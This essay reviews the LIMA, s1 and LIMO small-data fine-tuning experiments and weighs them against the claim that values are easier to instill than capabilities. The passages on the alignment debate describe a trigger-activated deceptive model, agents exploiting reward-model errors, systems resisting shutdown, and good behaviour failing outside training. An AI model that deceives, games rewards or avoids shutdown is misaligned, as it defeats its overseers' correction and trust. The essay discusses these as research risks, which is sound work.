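# Reasoning from a Thousand Examples, and the Claim That Values Are Uniquely Cheap to Instill

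## The claim that values are cheap to instill, and the dataset behind it

The asymmetry claim is a position in the debate over AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the aims people intend for them. It holds that a language model needs far less data to take on values than to gain capabilities. Values here are stable dispositions that settle what a model does when aims conflict, including in situations unlike its training. Capabilities are the things it can do, such as writing a program or proving a theorem. A common fear is that advanced AI will gain abilities faster than it learns to behave well, and that looks less likely if good behaviour takes much less data to instill. An experiment in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) looks like direct support for the claim because it turned a raw language model into a passable assistant with only 1,000 examples.

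Building an assistant begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage. The model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, some arithmetic and a great deal about how people argue and judge one another, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing a list of exam problems.

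Developers then train the base model further until it follows requests and holds a conversation, and the result is called an instruction-tuned model. One way to do this is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model still learns to predict tokens, but the text now consists of example responses. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own outputs, each output gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. This variant is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In mathematics or programming, a simple check of the answer can provide the score. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on these later stages, describes SFT as the step that teaches formatting and lays the base for following instructions. It says that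 training on human preferences mostly affects style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

Meta pretrained LLaMA 65B, the 65-billion-parameter base model behind LIMA, on about 1.4 trillion tokens. The 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained roughly 750,000 tokens, so the model had already processed nearly two million tokens for each one in the fine-tuning set.

### What LIMA did and found

LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", and the team, mostly at Meta, wanted to know how much the later stages of training contribute. They collected prompts that were as varied as possible and paired them with answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. Four hundred pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half of them from its science and technology sections. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 were short stories and poems from a Reddit forum for creative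 writing, and 50 came from an existing research collection of language tasks. The team wrote both the prompts and the answers for the last 200. In 13 of the 1,000 pairs, the prompt was toxic or malicious and the answer declined some or all of it.

The team worked hard to make the answers uniform. From Stack Exchange they kept only top answers with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and removed any that were written in the first person or referred to other answers. They changed the standard opening of wikiHow articles from "This article" to "The following answer". They picked the Reddit pieces by hand, because the most popular replies tend to be jokes. In the answers they wrote themselves, they often acknowledged the question before answering it, since early trials had suggested that a consistent format helped.

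They then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on the set using only supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. The model's error on held-out text, the usual guide for when to stop training, got worse as its answers got better. So they also relied on human judgment to decide when to stop, choosing a version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the data by reading its answers to 50 held-out prompts.

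For the main test, the researchers collected one answer to each of 300 new prompts from LIMA and five other assistants. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with each other assistant's and said which was better, or that neither was significantly better. LIMA's answer was equal or preferred in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF. Results were similar when GPT-4 replaced the crowd workers as judge, and it preferred LIMA's answer to its own 19% of the time.

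Those headline percentages add ties to wins. A critique on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, objected to exactly this. The post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, pulls the two apart:

| Opponent | LIMA's answer better | Neither clearly better | Opponent's answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
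| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Using a simple statistical model to divide up the ties, the critic estimates that LIMA would win 29% of its contests with GPT-4 and 54% of those with DaVinci003. The critic also complains that Zhou and colleagues ran no standard benchmarks, so readers couldn't tell from the paper whether LIMA's pleasant answers were also accurate. One commenter defended the choice because benchmarks have faults too, such as test questions that leak into training data. That is a fair point, but crowd workers comparing two answers to an everyday question judge how good each one looks to them, and they can rate a fluent but wrong answer highly.

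The Alpaca row is the most informative in the table because it compares two datasets directly. Alpaca 65B and LIMA started from the same base model, but Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples and LIMA on 1,000. The smaller, more careful dataset won by two to one. The other opponents also had different base models, and some were commercial products whose developers may have had millions of real user prompts to train on. All five sets of answers date from April 2023, so the table compares LIMA with assistants that developers have long since replaced.

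Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers on an absolute scale. Half were excellent and another 38% met the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, the failure rate rose from 12% to 20%, a difference too small to mean much with so few prompts.

To find out why so few examples worked, the team ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient at a time, on a smaller LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the model's answers from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 examples from Stack Exchange, where the questions vary, led to higher scores than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the score by half a point. Increasing the number of examples of the same kind up to 16-fold did not raise the score.

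The flat line matters most to the asymmetry claim, but it has some weaknesses. The grading instructions reserve the top mark for answers that use headings, bullet points or numbered lists, so the score partly measures layout, which a model might learn from its first few hundred examples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that Stack Exchange and wikiHow may differ in more than diversity. They also report that the 7-billion-parameter model trained more stably with 2,000 examples than with 1,000, an early hint that the number of examples a model needs depends on how good the base model is.

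Two smaller experiments show how few examples it took to change LIMA's behaviour. The 1,000 training examples were all single questions and answers, and the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges in six of ten live chats. After retraining with 30 added dialogues, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In a similar trial, six examples of answers with a prescribed structure were enough for the model to write a marketing plan under five required headings, though its training data contained no marketing plans.

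Zhou and colleagues take these jumps as evidence that the model already had the ability and training only had to bring it out. They generalize this as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use in talking to people. A base model can continue a text in countless ways, for example in the voice of a forum troll or a patient teacher, and on this view later training only selects among them. If alignment is mainly a matter of style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

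The experiment tests the corollary, which is loose because it sets no threshold for "sufficiently." The LessWrong critic concedes this in the comments below the post. Even a clear success would not rule out rival hypotheses, since a small dataset might suffice for some reason other than alignment being a matter of format.

### From a thousand examples to a claim about values

The reasoning that leads from results like LIMA's to the asymmetry claim has four steps:

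1. About a thousand examples are enough to align a pretrained model.
2. Capabilities take vast amounts of data.
3. So values are simpler to learn than capabilities.
4. So, as models become more capable, their alignment should keep pace.

This chain is a reconstruction from a scattered debate. Zhou and colleagues assert only the first step. By "alignment" they mean training a model to serve users well, and they never mention risks from advanced AI. They conclude that the work shows the potential of tackling alignment's complex issues "with a simple approach". The post *MetaAI* does draw a consequence for AI risk, but only conditionally. It argues that if the superficial alignment hypothesis were true, developers could pretrain a model on the whole internet, fine-tune it on a curated set of safe and competent responses, and have a safe machine for answering questions. The same recipe would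 make an automated alignment researcher possible.

The critic then denies the condition, with an argument that does not depend on LIMA's scores. A base model gives some probability to every kind of writer in its training text, including dishonest ones. Fine-tuning on good answers raises the probability of writers who would produce those answers. But a deceiver who behaves well until some trigger arrives would produce them too, so the examples do not distinguish that deceiver from an honest writer. Another commenter replied that the hypothesis does not claim that fine-tuning eliminates bad responses. That is right about the wording, but it also means the hypothesis falls far short of a claim about values, which have to hold even in situations the examples did not cover.

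The experiment does not test step 2. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how much data any capability requires, and the vast data that step 2 refers to is pretraining data, from which a model also learns what people count as kind, fair or cruel. Counting all of those tokens toward capabilities and only the last thousand examples toward values settles the comparison by how the data is categorized.

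Later work also makes the first step harder to interpret. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's written account of how its model should behave, before giving them alignment fine-tuning. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which Model Spec the earlier documents had discussed. The effect of a small fine-tuning set on a model's values therefore depends on the training that came before it.

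### Arguments for easy values that do not rest on LIMA

The best-known defenders of the idea that values are easy to instill do not argue from small datasets. In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge starts from a conjecture, made in passing in a paper on RLHF, that a reward model usually generalizes better than the model it trains. A model generalizes when it keeps working in cases unlike its training data. Millidge uses the conjecture to argue against a central thesis of the pessimists, that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

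He gives several reasons. In practice, he points out, the reward model is often a very small component on top of a large language model, sometimes a single layer, and nobody has had to put serious effort into training it. Theory suggests that judging is easier than producing, as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Uncertainty also matters less when judging. A system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually lose little, while a system unsure how to bring an outcome about has to explore well. He adds that people criticize outcomes far more readily than they achieve them, and that children know what they want long before they can get it. Since humans love to discuss values, pretraining data contains ample material on them, and he concludes that values come out of general unsupervised learning mostly "for free".

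This argument compares judging with acting, and doesn't mention LIMA or a count of fine-tuning examples. The engineering evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A reward model with a tiny final layer still relies on everything the language model beneath it has learned, so the small layer shows that judgments of value are easy to read off a good base model, but not whether they were easy to learn. The argument from proof-checking also applies imperfectly, because a judge has no fixed list of steps to verify when assessing the consequences of an unfamiliar plan.

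The part about pretraining has since found some support. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models, found that they differed significantly along several dimensions of human value, and traced the differences to the base models they were built on. So models do acquire values in pretraining, as Millidge supposes, but those values vary between base models, and a developer who relies on pretraining to supply them gets whichever ones the base model has.

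Millidge writes that he does not fully understand how to instill values into the part of an agent that acts without explicit planning. He also warns that an agent optimizing hard against a reward model may find and exploit the reward model's errors, especially when the agent is a much stronger network.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose make a broader case in their essay "AI is easy to control" (2023). They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, according to Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argue, in part, that values are easy to learn. In their view, values cannot be very complex, because nearly everyone in a society shares and understands them and children pick them up within a few years. Science and technology don't face that limit because people divide the labour. Pope and Belrose add that present models can already judge the morality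 of complicated actions, and that an AI that learned morality first would want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful.

The rest of the case concerns the training method. Developers can access every parameter of a network and compute how each should change to improve a score, which nobody can do with a human brain. Pope and Belrose call this white-box optimization. In a comment under Byrnes's post, Belrose said their arguments hold as long as developers use some kind of white-box optimization to align the system, even if future AI doesn't resemble a language model. This part of the case therefore doesn't depend on the results one team got from fine-tuning LLaMA.

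Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long pessimistic about AI, thought the passage on values was confused. He writes in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that nobody disputed that an AI will be able to work out what humans want. He thinks the hard part is getting it to care, and he expects that by default it won't. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had missed the point, because the essay's claim was about the order in which a model learns concepts and how easily it comes to base decisions on human values. Pope maintained that any natural path of increasing learning capacity leads to an aligned AI before an AI able to destroy civilization. Pope's version of the claim is stronger, and it would answer Soares if it were established. But the essay's examples mostly concern moral judgment, and a model can judge well while basing its choices on something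 else.

Soares expects the opposite, for reasons that have little to do with data. He argues that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because one simple logical structure underlies them all, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie every sum about apples. Enough training therefore pushes a system towards general competence from almost any starting point. But that structure doesn't determine the system's aims, and nothing comparably strong pushes them towards the intended ones. Nearly any aim also gives a competent agent a reason to avoid being shut down, which works against any restraint that training has added. Soares compares training to evolution, which selected human ancestors for reproductive success but produced people who enjoy food and sex and invented condoms.

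Soares illustrates the danger with an invented company whose staff train a system to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral dilemmas correctly. This proves easy, and they conclude that they were lucky. Then the system becomes competent far outside its training, but its good behaviour does not carry over. If Soares is right, successes like LIMA's are to be expected beforehand whether or not disaster follows, and he says that good answers to moral questions would not count as evidence against him. He admits that, inconveniently, people have already seen most of the warning evidence he expects. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might systems that pass certain thresholds of ability without losing their good behaviour. Pope rejects the evolutionary analogy entirely, arguing that evolution and machine learning differ in the very causal details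 that produced the human result.

The alignment researcher Sam Marks, also commenting under Byrnes's post, takes a position between them. He agrees that AI systems should have no great difficulty imitating human value judgments, but he worries about the signal that training rewards. Suppose that throughout fine-tuning a person presses a thumbs-up button whenever the model has made them happy. The button press and the happiness coincide in every example, so a model that knows about both could come to care about either. Even if happiness is easy to understand, that doesn't determine which one the model will care about, and neither would more examples of the same kind.

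People who call values cheap may therefore be making claims of different strength. The mildest is that some feasible amount of training instills values, without comparing them to anything else. Pope and Belrose accept this claim, Millidge leans towards it, and Soares rejects it for any system capable enough to be dangerous. To support it, an experiment would have to show that training on a small dataset produces dispositions that last in new situations, which LIMA's preference tests did not measure.

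A bolder version of the claim is that values are easier to instill than capabilities, which requires a single measure that applies to both. Millidge argues for this on the grounds that judging is easier than acting. Pope's version is about timing. It requires only that models acquire values before the capabilities that could destroy a civilization, so a harmless skill that turned out to be equally easy to instill would not refute it.

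The strongest version of the claim is that a model can learn values from less fine-tuning data than anything else. None of these writers asserts it, but the inference from LIMA depends on it, because good behaviour from a small dataset shows something special about values only if small datasets can't also teach impressive skills. One skill learned from equally little data would refute the claim, and in 2025 s1 and LIMO reported large gains in competition mathematics from 1,000 and 817 worked solutions.

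## The two experiments: s1 and LIMO

Both experiments follow LIMA's recipe but use different training examples. Each example is a hard problem, usually in mathematics, with a reasoning trace and a final answer, where LIMA used a request and a polished reply. A reasoning trace is the working a model writes out before it answers. It often runs to thousands of words and includes false starts, second thoughts and checks.

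Interest in these traces grew after September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that wrote long traces and solved more problems the longer it worked on them. Researchers call this effect test-time scaling, because the extra computation goes into answering a question rather than into training. OpenAI kept its method secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1's performance in January 2025 with its model R1, but it used reinforcement learning on millions of samples, in several stages. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get both strong reasoning and test-time scaling.

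### How the s1 team chose 1,000 examples

The team began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a large public collection of mathematics problems, and much of the rest from olympiads and exams, including some in the sciences. They also added a few of their own, such as probability questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in statistics. They sent every question to Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google model that shows its reasoning, and saved the reasoning trace and answer. They removed questions that overlapped with the tests they planned to use.

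Then they cut the pool down in three steps. For quality, they removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, such as those that referred to a missing picture. For difficulty, they gave the remaining questions to two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and dropped every question that either solved. They intended to train the larger model, so this step left only questions it had failed. For diversity, they had another language model sort the questions by subject, then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew one question from it, favoring long traces, until they had 1,000 questions from 50 subjects.

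Because the problems were selected for difficulty, Gemini also struggled with them, and only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces reach a correct answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect traces because they wanted to capture the reasoning process more than the results. With so many wrong answers in the training data, the model probably did not gain much by memorizing solutions.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which, unlike the LLaMA model behind LIMA, was already instruction-tuned. They used only supervised fine-tuning, with five passes through the 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours.

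### Budget forcing

The second half of the s1 method, budget forcing, involves no training. The fine-tuned model has learned from its training examples to put a marker between its reasoning trace and its final answer. Budget forcing is a simple way for a developer to override when that marker appears while the model is running.

To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker itself once the trace reaches a set length, and the model has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software replaces the marker with "Wait" when the model produces it. The model then continues from that word, which in human writing often comes just before someone notices an error.

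Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how many r's are in "raspberry". The model counts two and tries to finish. The software replaces the end of the trace with "Wait", and the model rereads the question, finds its mistake and correctly answers three.

The team found that scores stopped rising after about six extensions, and that suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that budget forcing also puts all the extra computation into a single line of reasoning, so a model that misunderstands the problem early on can recover only by revising its own text. Other methods generate many separate attempts and choose among them, for example by majority vote, so the model gets a fresh start each time.

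### What the s1 model gained

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME 2024), a contest for strong high-school students. Each of its 30 problems has a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. This avoids the main weakness of LIMA's evaluation, because a grader only has to compare two numbers and a fluent wrong answer gets no credit. The team also used MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists at about doctoral level. The number of correct answers is in brackets after each score.

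| Test | Starting model | After fine-tuning | With budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% (8 of 30) | 50.0% (15) | 56.7% (17) |
| MATH500 | 84.0% (420 of 500) | 92.6% (463) | 93.0% (465) |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0% (97 of 198) | 56.6% (112) | 59.6% (118) |

The AIME test has only 30 problems, so each one moves the score by 3.3 percentage points. A model that solves 15 of them could plausibly have a true success rate on such problems anywhere between a third and two thirds. To judge the gain from 8 to 15, it helps to look only at the problems where the outcome changed. If the training had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Seven gains and no losses would then be surprising, because chance would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. But nine gains and two losses would also take the score from 8 to 15, and chance would produce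 a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. The AIME result is therefore good evidence of improvement, but not overwhelming by itself.

The MATH500 result makes the case much stronger. Fine-tuning cut the number of wrong answers from 80 to 37, and so large a change on 500 problems is very unlikely to be luck. The gain of 15 questions on GPQA also supports the case, but some of the training examples were science questions, so this gain doesn't show that practice in mathematics carried over to science.

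The evidence for budget forcing is much weaker. It added two problems out of 30 on AIME, two on MATH500 and six on GPQA. The AIME gain could easily be chance. Extending the trace twice with "Hmm" or "Alternatively" left the AIME score at 15 problems, while "Wait" raised it to 16, but a one-problem difference is too small to show which word works best. If the effect is real, though, it matters for how many training examples capabilities require, because it improves a model's results without using any.

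The paper's best-known comparison is with o1-preview, an early release of OpenAI's o1 that scored 44.6% on the same exam. Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1 exceeds it by up to 27% on competition mathematics. That figure is relative, and the absolute difference is 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems. On GPQA, o1-preview stayed well ahead, with 73.3%.

### How much the selection mattered

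To test whether the careful selection mattered, the team trained the same model on other sets of examples. With 1,000 examples drawn at random from the original pool, the model scored 36.7% on AIME, or 11 problems. The starting model solved eight, so almost any 1,000 traces seem to help, but the model trained on the selected set solved four more problems than the one trained on the random set. The team estimates that the true gap between the two is between 3 and 27 percentage points. Choosing examples for diversity alone gave 26.7%, no better than the starting model, and choosing the longest traces gave 33.3%.

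On MATH500 these differences nearly disappear. The models trained on the 1,000-example sets all scored between 90% and 93%, against 84% for the starting model. AIME has only 30 problems, which is too few to tell whether selection matters mainly for very hard problems or the differences there are partly noise.

The most important comparison for the asymmetry claim is between the 1,000 selected examples and the full pool of 59,000. The model trained on the full pool scored 53.3% on AIME, one problem more than the model trained on the selected examples, but its training took 394 processor-hours instead of seven. The team's interval for the difference runs from -13 to +20 points, so the full pool could be anywhere from four problems worse to six problems better. Scores on the two larger tests were also nearly the same, which makes a large advantage for the full pool unlikely.

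This comparison shows that a developer with only the raw pool would have gained very little by using all of it. It does not isolate the effect of quantity, because the full pool also contains the easy and poorly formatted questions that the filters removed.

### LIMO's 800 problems

A few days after s1 came out, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) described a similar experiment in *LIMO*, short for "Less Is More for Reasoning". The team, led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also applied supervised fine-tuning to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The first LIMO model, released in February 2025, was trained on 817 examples and scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500. The team replaced the dataset with one of 800 examples in July 2025 and updated the paper, according to the project's public code page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025). The new model scored 63.3% and 95.6% on the same tests.

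The LIMO team began its search for these 800 examples with a far larger pool than the s1 team's, tens of millions of mathematics problems from sources ranging from competition archives to Chinese school exercises. It first discarded every problem that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, solved within four attempts. Then a stronger reasoning model, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output, tried each remaining problem 32 times. The team kept only the problems that this model solved between one and three times, because those it solved more often were too easy and those it never solved might have been too hard or had wrong reference answers. This left 2,125 problems.

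To get worked solutions, the researchers sampled several from each of three strong reasoning models, one of them R1. They read through the solutions together and concluded that the good ones were thorough, checked their own results, explored alternatives, and gave more detail where a step was difficult. Then they turned this judgment into a formula:

- 30% of a solution's score came from its length.
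- 20% came from words such as "check" and "verify".
- 25% came from tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might".
- 25% came from connecting words such as "therefore" and "since".

The formula adjusts the word counts for length, so a solution doesn't score well on them just by being long. The team kept the best-scoring solution to each problem, ranked the 2,125 problem-solution pairs, and took the top 800.

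The formula is a surprisingly crude measure of quality because it doesn't check whether an argument is valid. It measures the visible habits of careful reasoning, much as LIMA's editors looked for the visible habits of a helpful assistant, so a bad proof full of "perhaps" and "therefore" would score well.

Fine-tuning consisted of 15 passes through the 800 examples in batches of 64, which comes to fewer than 200 adjustments of the model's parameters.

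### LIMO's results against much larger datasets

Ye and colleagues tested the model on ten benchmarks. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same starting model on two much larger public datasets. The first, OpenThoughts, has 114,000 examples in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles, with solutions by R1. The second is a random sample of 100,000 problems from a version of NuminaMATH with worked solutions. The table gives the scores, in percent, on eight benchmarks and the average over all ten.

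| Test | Starting model | OpenThoughts (114,000) | NuminaMath (100,000) | LIMO (800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 50.2 | 6.5 | 63.3 |
| MATH500 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 59.2 | 95.6 |
| Chinese high-school league, 2024 | 27.3 | 74.1 | 11.2 | 84.2 |
| Chinese college entrance exam, 2024 | 72.1 | 63.2 | 49.4 | 91.1 |
| Chinese graduate entrance exams | 48.2 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 83.9 |
| Chinese elementary mathematics | 56.7 | 39.0 | 36.2 | 76.2 |
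| Minerva (undergraduate science and mathematics) | 41.2 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 52.2 |
| GPQA | 48.0 | 42.9 | 25.8 | 70.7 |
| Average of all ten tests | 49.9 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 78.1 |

LIMO beat its starting model on every test, by an average of 28.2 points. The 45.8-point improvement in the paper's abstract is LIMO's lead over the NuminaMath model, which training had made worse than the model it started from.

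LIMO also scored higher than QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, on all ten tests, and higher than o1-preview on nine. Its lead over QwQ-32B-Preview on AIME is four problems, which is weak evidence by itself, but leads on all ten tests are hard to explain by luck.

The science results are the most interesting because LIMO's training data contained only mathematics. Its GPQA score rose from 48.0% to 70.7%, more than double s1's gain on GPQA Diamond with a training set that included science. A few hundred mathematics solutions can't have taught the model much chemistry or biology. More likely, the training gave it a way of working through problems that helped it use what it already knew.

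The Chinese tests are weaker evidence of transfer. Ye and colleagues present them as an unfamiliar kind of problem in an unfamiliar language, since the training set was built mainly for English-language competitions. But the pool they chose examples from included Chinese exercises and exam papers, so the 800 examples may include some Chinese problems. The team checked for word sequences that overlapped with the tests and found none. They also used recent Chinese exams to reduce the risk that the model had seen the questions in pretraining.

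That risk is greater with AIME 2024. Students took the exam in February 2024 and Alibaba released Qwen2.5 that September, so the model's pretraining text may have included the problems and their solutions. GAIR-NLP reports that the original 817-example model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, which students took after Qwen2.5 came out. That is about 13 problems, compared with 17 for the same model on the 2024 exam. The drop might reflect a harder exam, memorized problems or ordinary variation. Without the starting model's score on the 2025 exam, we can't tell how much the training helped there.

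Training on the larger datasets sometimes made the model worse. The NuminaMath model fell below its starting point on all ten tests, and the OpenThoughts model lost ground on the Chinese college entrance exam, elementary mathematics and GPQA. Ye and colleagues blame unfiltered solutions in the first case and, more tentatively, unfocused problems in the second. They rightly argue that the differences come only from the training data, because all the models share a starting point, but the datasets differ in far more than size. NuminaMath's solutions are ordinary worked answers without the long exploratory traces that R1 writes, so training on them probably taught the model to write less before answering. OpenThoughts does contain long traces, and training on it raised the AIME score from 16.5% to 50.2%. The fairest reading is that 800 examples chosen for hard mathematics beat 114,000 chosen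 for several purposes.

### What made LIMO's examples work

Three further experiments separate some of the factors. In the first, Ye and colleagues took 500 problems from their dataset for which they had several correct solutions and used their scoring formula to sort the solutions into five levels. Performance on both AIME and MATH500 fell with each step down from the highest level. All the solutions were correct and the problems were identical, so the difference came from how the solutions were written. Together with the wrong answers in the s1 data, this suggests that the examples work mainly by demonstrating a long, self-checking style of reasoning. But longer solutions also contain more text to learn from, and length makes up 30% of the score, so the experiment can't separate the effect of careful reasoning from the effect of more text.

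The second experiment varied the difficulty of the problems. The team trained separate models on 500 easy problems, 500 intermediate ones and 500 from past AIME exams, all with solutions by R1. Changing only the problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 16 points, to 51.5%. The weaker set therefore gave about 35%, still twice the starting model's score. Some of the hardest set's advantage may come from practice on problems from the same competition as the test. But the model trained on that set also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without any MATH problems in its training data, so harder problems seem to help for reasons other than familiarity with the test.

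In the third experiment, the researchers varied the number of examples. They ranked all 2,125 problems by the quality of their best solution and trained on the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000. Training on 400 examples raised the AIME score from 16.5% to 57.5%, or from about 5 problems to 17. The score was 63.3% with 800 examples, 64.2% with 1,200, and 69.6%, about 21 problems, with 2,000. On MATH500 the scores stayed between 94.8% and 95.8% at every size reported.

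Ye and colleagues describe this as an early plateau, but on AIME it looks more like a steep rise followed by a slow one. Going from 800 examples to 2,000 added 6.3 points, slightly more than going from 400 to 800, even though the team's own measure ranked the added examples lower. The largest set did best, so less was not more in this experiment. But the results do support the view that the first few hundred examples account for most of the gain, which is enough to cast doubt on the asymmetry claim.

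The results also depend heavily on the model being trained. After fine-tuning on the same 800 examples, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 2.5% on AIME, less than one problem, while the 72-billion version scored 68.3%. An earlier generation of Qwen at the same 32-billion size reached only 9.2%. The figure of 800 therefore reflects how much further training one particular model needed rather than a fixed requirement of the skill.

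### Two scores for the same starting model

s1 and LIMO began with the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but the two teams report different starting scores for it. On AIME 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues give 26.7% and Ye and colleagues give 16.5%, a difference of about three problems. On MATH500 the scores are 84.0% and 79.4%, which amounts to 23 problems.

Part of the AIME gap may come from how the teams generated the answers. The s1 team always took the most probable next token, so each problem got a single answer. On its smallest tests, the LIMO team allowed some randomness in choosing tokens and averaged over four attempts at each problem. Averaging evens out lucky and unlucky attempts, but the AIME score still depends on only 30 problems. On MATH500 both teams took the most probable token, so the gap there probably comes from something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the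 automatic grading.

Hariri and colleagues argue that researchers should treat all these choices as part of what they evaluate, because accuracy figures without them are hard to compare between papers. The two baselines illustrate the problem. When each model is measured from its own team's baseline, LIMO gained 46.8 points on AIME and s1 gained 23.3 before budget forcing, so LIMO's training looks twice as effective. Measured from the s1 team's baseline, LIMO's gain falls to 36.6 points. The final scores, 63.3% for LIMO and 56.7% for s1 with budget forcing, are two problems apart, which is too close to rank the two recipes. With either baseline, both teams found large gains from very few examples.

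### The parallel with LIMA

Both teams connect their results to LIMA. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples have such an effect because the model had already seen a great deal of reasoning among the trillions of tokens in its pretraining data. In their view, fine-tuning activates an existing ability, and budget forcing extends it further. They compare this with LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis.

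Ye and colleagues chose the name LIMO to echo LIMA, and they describe their work as extending LIMA's approach to reasoning. They had reason to doubt that the approach would transfer, since reasoning may require far more computation than adopting an answer format. They argue that a few hundred examples can elicit sophisticated reasoning under two conditions, which they call the LIMO hypothesis. The model must already have the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the examples must demonstrate clear, detailed reasoning that encourages it to deliberate at length. When both conditions hold, they argue, the number of examples needed doesn't depend on how hard the task is. To elicit a skill here means to bring out, through prompting or light training, one that the model already has but doesn't use by default.

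Neither team discusses whether values take less data to instill than capabilities, but the parity objection to the asymmetry claim rests mainly on what their results show, that some capabilities respond to as little data as LIMA used. As in LIMA, the examples teach a format, in this case a long reasoning trace. But this format changes which problems a model can solve, because the model can use each step it writes down in the next one. Ye and colleagues call this room for written working a "cognitive workspace". In mathematics, at least, teaching a model how to lay out its answer can raise its measured ability, so the line between format and capability is harder to draw than Zhou and colleagues suggested in LIMA.

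## Skills already present after pretraining and skills added by fine-tuning

s1 and LIMO both describe their fine-tuning as bringing out an ability the model already had. Higher test scores can't establish this, because scores would also rise if the examples had taught the model new mathematics. The difference matters for the asymmetry claim. If pretraining had already supplied the skill, a few hundred reasoning traces did the same kind of job as LIMA's examples, and most of the training needed for the skill happened in pretraining. If the traces created the skill, then a few hundred examples can be enough to teach a model a serious capability it lacked.

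### Three cases and a test

Take a particular model, a task, and a score that counts as success. The skill then falls into one of three cases:

- The model uses the skill by default if it reaches the score when someone simply asks it to do the task.
- The skill is latent if the model falls short when asked, but pretraining has already supplied the components and a small intervention, such as a different prompt or light training, gets the model to use them.
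- The training creates the skill if some component was missing and the training supplied it.

Suppose a model can multiply single digits, add and carry, but gets long products wrong when it answers immediately. If telling it to write out the steps fixes this, the skill was already present. But the model can't play a board game invented last week unless the prompt includes the rules, so training it on the rules adds a new skill.

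"Small" needs a limit, because enough training can give a model almost any skill. One way to set the limit is in bits, through task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches the score when it can call on the model. Few experiments measure that, but three simpler questions help to tell a latent skill from a created one:

1. Does the gain exceed what the examples could have taught?
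2. Does it reach topics that the examples never covered?
3. Does it depend on the starting model?

A single algebra problem contains no geometry, so if training on it improves a model's geometry, the model must already have had some skill at geometry. If the whole skill came from the examples, they should help two models of the same size by similar amounts.

Neither a broad gain nor a larger gain in stronger models shows on its own that a skill was present before fine-tuning. A broad gain could come from a general habit that fine-tuning created from nothing, such as checking every step. A stronger model may gain more because it learns new material faster.

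### An easy case: training on one problem

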